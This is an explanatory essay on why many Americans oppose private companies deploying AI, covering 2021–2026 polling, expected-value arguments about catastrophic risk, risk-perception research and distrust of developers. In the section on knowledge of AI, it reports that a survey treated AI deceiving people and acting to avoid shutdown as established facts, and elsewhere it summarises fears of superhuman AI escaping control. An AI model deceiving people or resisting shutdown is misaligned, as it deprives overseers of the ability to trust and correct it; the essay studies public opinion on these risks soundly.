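# Why many people oppose private companies deploying transformative technology without asking them

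## What people object to, and how many object

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change how most of the population lives and works, including those who never chose to use it. Electric power, the car and the internet were earlier examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one. Private companies build AI and decide when to release it. Through 2026, most American adults told pollsters that it was moving too fast.

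Only a few firms, known in the field as frontier AI companies, build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Everyday use is also concentrated in a few products. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 44% used OpenAI's ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Anthropic's Claude.

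Deployment means putting a technology into general use, as distinct from researching or building it. In the United States, a company tests its own AI system and decides whether to deploy it. No federal agency has to license a chatbot first, whereas the Food and Drug Administration has to approve a new drug. The product then spreads as people choose to use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023, 18% of adults told Pew they had used it, and by February 2026 the share was 44%, though Pew had by then changed the question somewhat.

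Firms also add AI to things people already use. Six in ten adults in the Pew survey read the AI summaries that now appear above search results, and another one in ten could not say whether they ever had. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. People who avoid AI still compete for jobs with people who use it, and still read text that chatbots wrote. Each step is a transaction between a firm and a customer, but together these transactions change the whole society, and nobody asked the public whether it wanted the overall change.

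People who complain that nobody asked them may want either consultation or authorisation. Consultation means asking the public for its views before a decision, without giving it the power to refuse, so a company can consult widely and still go ahead despite objections. Authorisation is a binding public decision, by vote or through elected bodies, that permits or forbids something. A town council consults residents when it holds a hearing about a data centre (a building full of the computer servers that run AI and other online services), and decides whether to authorise the building when it votes on the permit.

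### Four things a person may object to

People can object to any of four things: the technology itself, its pace, its developer, or the process used to introduce it. Asking what would have to change for an objection to go away helps identify which kind it is.

Someone who says "I don't want machines doing people's thinking, whoever makes them" objects to the technology itself. Handing the work to a public laboratory or delaying it would not meet that objection.

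Someone who says "It may turn out well, but we need time to get used to it" objects to the pace. They would accept the same system from the same company some years later, once schools, courts and employers had adjusted.

Another respondent might say, "I'd be glad to have it from a public lab, but not from those companies." This person objects to the developer, and a change of ownership could resolve the objection without any change to the software.

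Another objection is "Nobody asked us." People who say this object to the procedure, and might tolerate even a rapid release by a private firm if Congress had voted for it. Good results alone would not settle their complaint, since a decision can turn out well even if the firm had no right to make it.

People with these different objections can all honestly give the same answer to the usual polling question, that AI is moving too fast. Those who reject the technology would object to it at any speed. Those who want time to adjust mean the answer literally. Those who distrust the companies think they are hurrying because they are racing each other for money, and those who wanted a say think AI has moved ahead of voters and their representatives.

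People seldom object to only one thing. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, a truck driver in rural Minnesota named Ron Theusch fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, which is a fear about the technology. But he also says of AI's course, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", which is closer to a complaint about procedure. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, is frustrated that the government lets the companies do whatever they want. Her complaint could be about the developers or about the lack of a public decision, and she may well not separate the two.

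Slingshot Strategies, a political consultancy, collected a larger set of such remarks for its *FOCUS POLL* (2026) by asking 1,087 adults to speak their answers into a microphone in March and April 2026. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the spread of false information. A musician in California complained that companies use artists' past work without paying current artists, that AI takes people's jobs, and that the money flows upward. This complaint is about both the technology and the developer, and arguably about consent as well. Most participants had little to say about particular AI companies because they could not tell them apart, so many who object to the developer probably mean private technology firms in general rather than OpenAI or Google specifically. The consultancy chose which remarks to publish, so the remarks are better evidence that mixed objections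 exist than of how common they are.

### The main American readings

In 2026, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI development, in slightly different words. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, let people choose between "too fast", "too slow" and "about right". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results, which the centre published in October. Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and let people say they were not sure.

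The polling firm YouGov asked about the pace of AI twice for the magazine The Economist. In early May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added a "don't know" option.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
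|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 17–23 February | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 1,549 | 71% | 27% | 2% | no such option |
| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC (Labow; Fortune) | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

The margins of error are 2.9 percentage points for AP-NORC and 3.5 for each of the YouGov polls. Excluding people who were not sure, 65% to 75% of respondents chose "too fast" in each of the four polls. A Fox News poll from January found a somewhat lower figure, 59%, with 33% content with the pace, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Polling error is very unlikely to account for these majorities.

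Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This doesn't measure opposition, since people can be surprised by how fast AI is developing and still be pleased about it.

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. When asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, 17% expected it to be positive, 42% expected it to be negative, and about a third expected the good and the bad to balance. Respondents were far more hopeful about medical research, where 57% expected AI to do good, which suggests that the public does not reject the technology in every use.

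Expecting harm is also different from objecting. Someone can expect AI to be bad for the country and still think companies have every right to sell it. And among the small group who expected a very positive impact, 43% still told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Changes since 2021, and who objects most

Pew Research Center has the longest run of comparable figures. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) lists the yearly results.

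| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months in which the public could use ChatGPT. The wording of the question changed only once, between 2021 and 2022, when the survey stopped describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share of concerned people moved by a single point between those years, so the new wording cannot explain the later jump. Since 2023 the national figure has been almost flat, through three years in which the systems improved enormously and far more people started using them.

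Adults under 30 are the exception. In 2021, 31% of them were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any age group. That share rose to 39% by 2024 and 55% in June 2026, the first majority Pew had found among them. Among people aged 65 and over, it was 59%.

Which age group is more negative about AI depends on the question. In the early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, against 64% of those under 30 (YouGov, 2026). Yet the under-30s were the most likely to worry about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. In Pew's February survey, 48% of under-30s expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. People under 30 also expressed more concern than people aged 60 and over in the AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune. Because the more negative age group changes with the question,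 the answers probably don't all reflect a single underlying dislike of AI. The older YouGov respondents may have been thinking of how quickly things change, and the younger ones of what AI will do to their working lives, but nobody asked them to explain.

Views also differ by party, though the size of the gap is uncertain. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 9 points in the first YouGov poll (77% and 68%) and 5 points in the second (71% and 66%), in which independents were lower than both at 59%. In all three polls, most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

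Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's concern question in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. In the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, about half were more concerned. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier polling, found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons. Much the same kind of software is available in all these countries, so the level of concern must depend partly on something else. That could be trust in government, the state of the job market or who owns the companies, but the comparison doesn't show which.

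### Why the polls cannot identify the object

Opposition is hard to measure partly because "AI" means different things to different people. Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked what technology came to mind, and the answers ranged from chatbots to smartwatches and science fiction. Two people who both answer "too fast" may therefore be picturing very different technologies. Dreksler and colleagues warn in their review that AI is a shifting concept and that results depend heavily on how a question frames it.

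Even if everyone pictured ChatGPT, a pollster still couldn't tell whether they objected to the new technology, how quickly it came, the private companies supplying it, or the lack of a vote. In the United States, all four came together. No American has lived with frontier AI that a public agency built or that voters approved first, so pollsters have no comparison group, and interviewing more people would not create one.

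A poll asking whether AI is moving too fast doesn't show how many people object to the technology itself and how many object only to the companies. In a hypothetical example, 64% of people in each of two countries say it is moving too fast. In the first country, 50% of the population reject the technology and 14% object only to the companies. In the second, 14% reject the technology and 50% object only to the companies. If both governments moved all frontier AI into public laboratories, and people reacted exactly as their reasons imply, opposition would fall to 50% in the first country and 14% in the second.

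More specific questions are a little more informative. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine the development of superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. The top choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies, with technology companies fourth (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These answers show who people want to decide, but not how many would stop objecting if scientists took over. Nearly three-quarters of adults in the same survey favoured slow, heavily regulated development, but that option combined pace with public control, so nobody could choose one without the other.

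Questions about control have a similar weakness. A majority of respondents in Pew Research Center (2025) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* reports that a majority felt they had little or no control over whether it is used in their lives. Some of these people surely object to the procedure, but others might be satisfied with a switch that turns off the AI summaries in their search results. Such a switch would let each user choose without giving the public a say in whether the technology is deployed. Questions about trust are also hard to interpret, since a person who dislikes AI is likely to distrust whoever sells it, and the answer does not show which feeling came first.

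There is some evidence that people can turn against one part of the AI business without thinking worse of the technology itself. Annenberg repeated its survey in June and July 2026, mostly with the same people. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area had risen from 49% to 61% in about four months. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. To find out how many of the 64% object to each aspect of AI's arrival, a researcher would have to change one aspect, such as who supplies it, keep everything else the same, and see how many people change their answer.

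## The view that the risk is not worth taking

Some people who oppose AI would still oppose it if a university or a government agency were building it. They think it might cause a catastrophe, and that its benefits to most people aren't worth the risk. They can hold this view even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely and are quite enthusiastic about the benefits, because their objection depends on how large the possible loss is compared with the possible gain.

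### A bet with two outcomes

The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the simplest version, the technology causes a catastrophe with probability p, and a person loses an amount L. Otherwise it goes well, and the person gains b. The expected value is then

EV = (1 − p)b − pL

and the bet is worth taking when this comes out above zero. Rearranging gives a break-even risk of b / (b + L). Someone who thinks the true probability is higher than that should refuse.

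Suppose the probability of catastrophe, p, is 2% and the loss each person would suffer, L, is 1,000. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. An ordinary citizen gains 10 if all goes well, perhaps through better medicine and cheaper services. The citizen's expected gain is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the bet is worth −10.2. An owner of the company would lose just as much in a catastrophe but gains 200 if all goes well, so for the owner the bet is worth 0.98 × 200 − 20 = +176.

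| | Gain if it goes well | EV at p = 2% | EV at p = 0.5% | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 10 | −10.2 | +4.95 | about 1% |
| Owner | 200 | +176 | +194 | about 16.7% |

The owner and the citizen agree on how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. They reach opposite conclusions because the owner gains twenty times as much from success. If the risk is between about 1% and 16.7%, going ahead is worth it for the owner but not for the citizen. An owner could therefore be honest about the danger and still run a risk that most citizens would refuse. Whether anyone may impose such a risk without consent is a separate moral question.

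Nobody can measure p for AI, and estimates vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of around 50% beforehand, though that audience was self-selected. Given the payoffs in the table, if both accepted the researchers' median of 5%, a citizen would refuse the bet and an owner would take it.

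Now suppose a more careful developer, one the citizen trusts, could cut p to 0.5%. The citizen's expected value rises to 9.95 − 5 = +4.95, although the benefit and the possible loss are unchanged. So a person can sincerely say that AI is too dangerous and mean that it is too dangerous in the hands of companies racing each other. A more careful developer they trusted would remove that objection.

Distrust can also lower b, the citizen's gain, because people who expect the owners to keep most of the money will put b lower than people who expect to share in it. At a risk of 2%, the citizen breaks even with a gain of about 20.4, so roughly doubling the citizen's share of the benefits would be enough to offset that risk. If ten more years of safety research would bring p down to 0.5%, the citizen should prefer waiting to either going ahead now or giving up AI altogether, provided the delay reduces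 the citizen's payoff by less than 4.95.

A person's objection is to the technology alone only if they believe that no developer, at any speed, could bring the risk below their break-even point. Some people believe this about superhuman AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, summarises the fear that an intelligence smarter than humans, with goals different from ours, could leave people behind or annihilate them. If researchers don't know how to give such a system the right goals, a well-meaning public laboratory would face the same problem as a private one. It might also get only one attempt. Engineers can study a plane crash and build a safer plane, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

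Some people who have worked on AI share the fear. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

### Risks people choose and risks imposed on them

People choose to take the risks of skiing, but the risk of an AI catastrophe would be imposed, meaning that it would result from someone else's decision and individuals could not decline it. People who had never used a chatbot would be as exposed as the heaviest users. This is one answer to a defender of AI who might ask why people who accept a risk of death from driving or skiing should refuse a similar risk from a far more useful technology.

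In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much this difference matters. He assumed that accident records show how much risk the public has been willing to accept, and that these preferences last long enough to predict future ones. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit for several voluntary and involuntary activities, then compared the two groups. According to *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), he found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

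Otway and Cohen then reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his results did not hold up. He had based his cube rule partly on miners, whose wages rose with the danger of the work. But miners would be paid something even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour to account for that, the relationship became nearly linear. For the voluntary activities, the best-fitting power was 1.8.

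The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily, and without it the best fit was about a sixth power. The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross, so there is no fixed ratio between them, whether 1,000 or any other number. Starr's value for electricity was also uncertain. He put it at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without electricity, but the industry's own output suggested at most about $100. Counting motor vehicles as involuntary is also odd, since most drivers choose to drive.

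Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important in whether people accept it. So the direction of Starr's finding is probably right, but the factor of 1,000 is best disregarded.

A deeper problem with inferring consent from accident records is that people may have put up with a danger because they knew little about it or had no alternative. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* argues that studies of what the public accepts can miss morally important features of a technology, especially when its risks cross borders or fall on later generations. An AI catastrophe would do both. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but that doesn't show that they accept a 2% chance of disaster, or any other chance.

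### Dread and the unknown

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues asked volunteers to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine features of the risk. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how well science understands it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The ratings fell into two clusters, which Slovic developed in later work. "Dread risk" covers dangers that are catastrophic, fatal, hard to control and instinctively frightening. "Unknown risk" covers dangers that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood.

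Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with the same 30 items and found the same two factors. Their participants rated nuclear power the second most dangerous item, behind handguns and well ahead of motor vehicles, although motor vehicles kill far more people every year. Dread had more influence than in 1978 and was more closely tied to whether a risk is involuntary and uncontrollable. In the original study, involuntariness had been grouped with the unknown risks.

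AI was not on the list, but superhuman AI would presumably score high on both factors because it is new, its makers do not fully understand it, and the feared outcome is sudden, universal and beyond anyone's control. A person who feels dread may demand a much lower p than the expected number of deaths would justify, or may assign a much larger L to a single disaster than to the same number of deaths spread over many years.

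The samples behind these findings are small and unusual. The 1978 volunteers were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, and Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through an online marketplace for odd jobs. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) used a larger sample of 382 people and included newer hazards such as fake news. They found the two factors again in the averaged ratings, but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. Dread and unfamiliarity therefore explain differences between hazards, such as why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than bicycles, better than they explain differences between people, such as why one neighbour fears AI and another doesn't.

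Sokolowska and Rey also found a very strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies Slovic's approach to AI, describes the same pattern across gene technology, nuclear energy and other fields. The more dangerous people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is. This complicates the expected-value argument, in which p and b are separate quantities. If people first decide how much they like AI and then choose both numbers to match, their estimate of the danger mostly reflects the dislike they started with.

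With AI, the potential benefits and risks probably rise together. Jones points out that the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously is also the most likely to threaten human existence, because both effects come from great capability. Someone who expects AI to stay a modest office tool has reason to expect only small benefits and small risks.

A harsher criticism is that dread is a bad guide. *Risk within Reason* argues that society gives too much weight to vivid, low-probability risks and to frontier technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate, while it neglects ordinary dangers such as cars and diet. This criticism has some force against the fear of trace chemicals, where toxicologists have data that could reassure people. It has less force against the fear of superhuman AI, because the researchers' own median estimate of 5% is not low for a disaster of this size.

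### How much risk would economic growth justify?

The citizen's gain of 10 was invented. Jones tries to replace it with something more principled by asking how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for very fast growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year adds as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. For any γ above 1, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can pass.

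In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). As people get richer, they value a year of life more compared with further growth. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the 1% chance of losing it then cancels the 10% gain.

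| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but with γ at 2 or 3, it should stop after a few years. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, whatever γ is. At that level of risk, it should stop once a year of life is worth five years' consumption, and a year of life is already worth six.

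Jones's second model is closer to the bet between citizen and owner. In it, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it, and Jones works out the highest risk worth accepting. That risk equals one minus the ratio of the value of the future without AI to the value of the future with it. This is the same break-even rule as before, b / (b + L), where L is the value of the future without AI and b is the value AI adds.

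With γ at 2 and Jones's other assumptions, the future without AI is worth 325 units. Growth of 10% a year instead of the usual 2% raises that to about 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. Infinite consumption tomorrow would raise the value only to its ceiling of 350, which would make the highest acceptable risk about 7%.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
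|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The best reply to the view that AI is a bad bet is in the last column of the table. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200, even quite cautious people should accept a risk of more than one in four. This is because the ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not the value of extra years of life. Jones (2025) says in lecture slides that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk counts.

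Jones leans towards values of γ above 1, as much of economics does, and he finds it unappealing that someone with log utility would accept almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. With γ above 1, the researchers' median estimate of 5% is about as much risk as growth alone could justify, or more. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease could easily accept a 5% risk. The disagreement is therefore largely about medicine, and Annenberg's respondents were also hopeful about AI in that field.

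Jones assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth, and concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. But the poor have reason to gamble only if some of the growth would reach them. A very rich owner gains little from more consumption, such as a fourth house, so if the owner's gain is 200, most of it must come from something else, such as power, fame or the satisfaction of beating a rival. The owner may also worry less about risk. Jones wonders in the slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse".

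Two of the model's simplifications favour going ahead. Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because either way each individual has a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it also prevents everything that would have come after, and would therefore set lower limits on acceptable risk.

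Later work has estimated how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, the usual American figure, then avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, in some scenarios, a planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption each year to avoid extinction risks that were initially tiny.

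### What Americans said about superhuman AI

Polls have found majorities against superhuman AI since at least 2023. That year, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked Americans about preventing superintelligence, and most did not want it built. Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* quotes Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who linked the result to a decade of disappointment with social media and growing distrust of technology executives.

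The most detailed survey came two years later, when the Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette to question 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI under current conditions. Another 16% were bought in, and the firm classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

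The 64% who were "not bought in" gave two different answers. About 30% of all adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and the rest of the 64%, roughly a third of all adults, would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable. The first group refuses the bet at any p that a developer could plausibly promise, while the second wants p lowered first. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled human professionals, 17% said never and 40% wanted proof of safety first, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible.

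Respondents also judged a list of reasons for and against superhuman AI. These are the shares who called each one a good reason.

| Good reason to develop it | | Good reason not to develop it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving major scientific challenges | 67% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Abundance and an end to scarcity | 66% | Potential human extinction | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
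| Ending disease, aging and death | 58% | Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Space exploration | 56% | Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities | 53% | Transforming society and its values | 61% |

The best reasons on each side did about equally well. Most people accepted that superhuman AI could do great good, but most still did not support it, like the citizen who would like the 10 but won't risk the 1,000 to get it.

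Loss of control, at 66%, and concentrated power, at 65%, differ by less than the margin of error. Loss of control is a danger of the technology itself, while the danger of concentrated power depends on who has it. But the question referred to "whoever creates" the technology, which would include a government, so the 65% aren't all objecting to private companies. The near-tie may also mean less than it seems, because every reason against fell between 61% and 66%, and many respondents may have approved of the whole list without weighing the items against each other.

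Answers to a different question were much less evenly balanced. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, cited by the Future of Life Institute, 74% were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and only 37% that it could end the human race. Being concerned about a possible outcome is different from calling it a good reason not to build something, but the 37-point gap is a reason not to read much into a one-point gap.

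The sponsor and the wording are both reasons to treat the results with care. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning group, and it presented the results as "a clear mandate" for caution. Before answering, respondents read that many AI researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks. The description they were given mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but not the researchers who think such systems are far off or easier to control. Few people would object to waiting for proof of safety when the question includes no downside to waiting.

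Technology companies ranked fourth overall among those who should decide about superhuman AI, but the ranking varied with how much people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 questions about what current systems can do and sorted them into three groups.

| Knowledge score | Share of sample | Not bought in | Loss of control a good reason against | First choice to decide on superhuman AI |
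|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 72% | 77% | International scientific organisations |
| Moderate | 61% | 64% | 66% | National regulators |
| Low | 15% | 49% | 52% | Technology companies |

Ignorance of AI evidently doesn't explain the opposition, since the people who scored best were the most opposed. High scorers were also more impressed by several of the benefits. For example, 69% of them called scientific progress a good reason to develop superhuman AI, against 59% of low scorers. They saw both more danger and more promise, whereas research in Slovic's tradition finds that people who see more risk in a technology tend to see less benefit.

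But the test partly measured fear. Two questions asked whether AI can already deceive people and whether it can take action to avoid being shut down. The correct answer to both was yes, so anyone who already thought AI was dangerous was more likely to score well. Other measures of knowledge gave the opposite result. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who work in AI. These people may know more than the test could show, or may have more to gain, like the owner in the example.

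Bryson Gillette also found that people who were not bought in were the most likely to trust nobody for guidance on AI safety, while those who were bought in tended to want technology companies to decide. So distrust of developers goes with seeing more risk, as we would expect if distrust raises p. The survey can't show how many people became distrustful first and fearful afterwards.

### How much risk the public would accept

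In September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults online for Politico, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, another 46% saw a large or moderate risk, and only 7% saw none. Heavy news coverage that week may have made respondents more worried.

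Many of the people who saw a serious risk did not want development to stop. In the same poll, 48% agreed that developers should pause work on more advanced systems, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Opinion was more evenly divided when the question was whether to trade the United States' lead for safety. 43% would let the country fall behind others if that made AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. Landymore reports that 58% of Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump voters. The two groups differed less on the size of the danger, which 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters rated as at least moderate, so some of the political disagreement must be about the benefits or about what would be lost by pausing.

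CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. The danger of humans misusing AI depends on who has it and what rules they follow, and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies.

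People may also fear extinction when a pollster asks about it but seldom think about it otherwise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This is hard to reconcile with the 66% who told Bryson Gillette that extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, unless people often agree with a reason without being moved by it. Many opponents may have reached the same verdict from a much less dramatic L, such as losing a career.

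None of these polls asked the public for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. The closest is a survey of national security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050, defined as the deaths of at least 10 million people. For 61%, the probability was already at or above the highest they would accept for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported this survey too. Former officials and retired officers are not a cross-section of the public, but few of these respondents can have been hostile to technology or to American power.

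Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that in aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. They decide in advance that a system able to do certain dangerous things will trigger extra safeguards, without stating how much risk of harm they consider acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for evidence that developers had consulted the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, and found none that Google DeepMind had consulted the public.

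## The view that the companies are the problem

Some people who would welcome AI from a university do not want it from OpenAI, Google or Meta. They may think the technology is promising and its dangers manageable, but expect private companies to manage them badly. If most opponents think this way, their apparent fear of AI is largely distrust of the companies that make it, and much of the opposition would fade if someone more trustworthy took over.

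### Why companies might choose badly

Suppose a company finds a fault in a new AI system. Waiting six months to fix it would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales, while releasing the system with the fault would do an expected $3 billion of damage to the public. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of that damage, or $300 million, it loses less by releasing the system early, so it does, although waiting would be better overall. The numbers are invented, but a company in this position could harm the public without anyone being dishonest.

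People suspected companies of putting profit first long before chatbots. *Public Attitudes to R&D and Businesses* (2026), from the British campaign group CaSE, quotes a man from Taunton who said of entrepreneurs that "all they're thinking about is the pound sign" and that they would suppress anything negative about a product. He was talking about business research in general. Even so, half of the British public would trust information about research from a large business.

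Competition pushes companies to release early, even when their managers would rather wait. If one company waits alone, its rivals take its customers, investors and engineers, and the public gets the risky product anyway. Every company might prefer a general slowdown and still release early because it can't count on the others to wait. That may be why Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed his September call for a slowdown to AI companies in general. People can object to the race without thinking badly of any particular executive, and replacing one would not satisfy them. A government laboratory might not satisfy them either, since it could race a foreign one.

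Many people also think AI companies are acting for their own gain. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 American adults by CBS News (2026), 78% thought the companies were trying to use AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many people evidently believe they have both good and bad motives. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether the people leading AI development represented respondents' interests, 5% thought they did and 47% thought they did not, up from 37% a year earlier. Nearly all the rest didn't know enough to answer.

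Outsiders also have few ways to check what a company tells them about safety, because the company controls the system, the data and most of the test results. They have to trust that the company is competent and will act in the public's interest. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, though the question covered any business that uses AI, not only those that build it.

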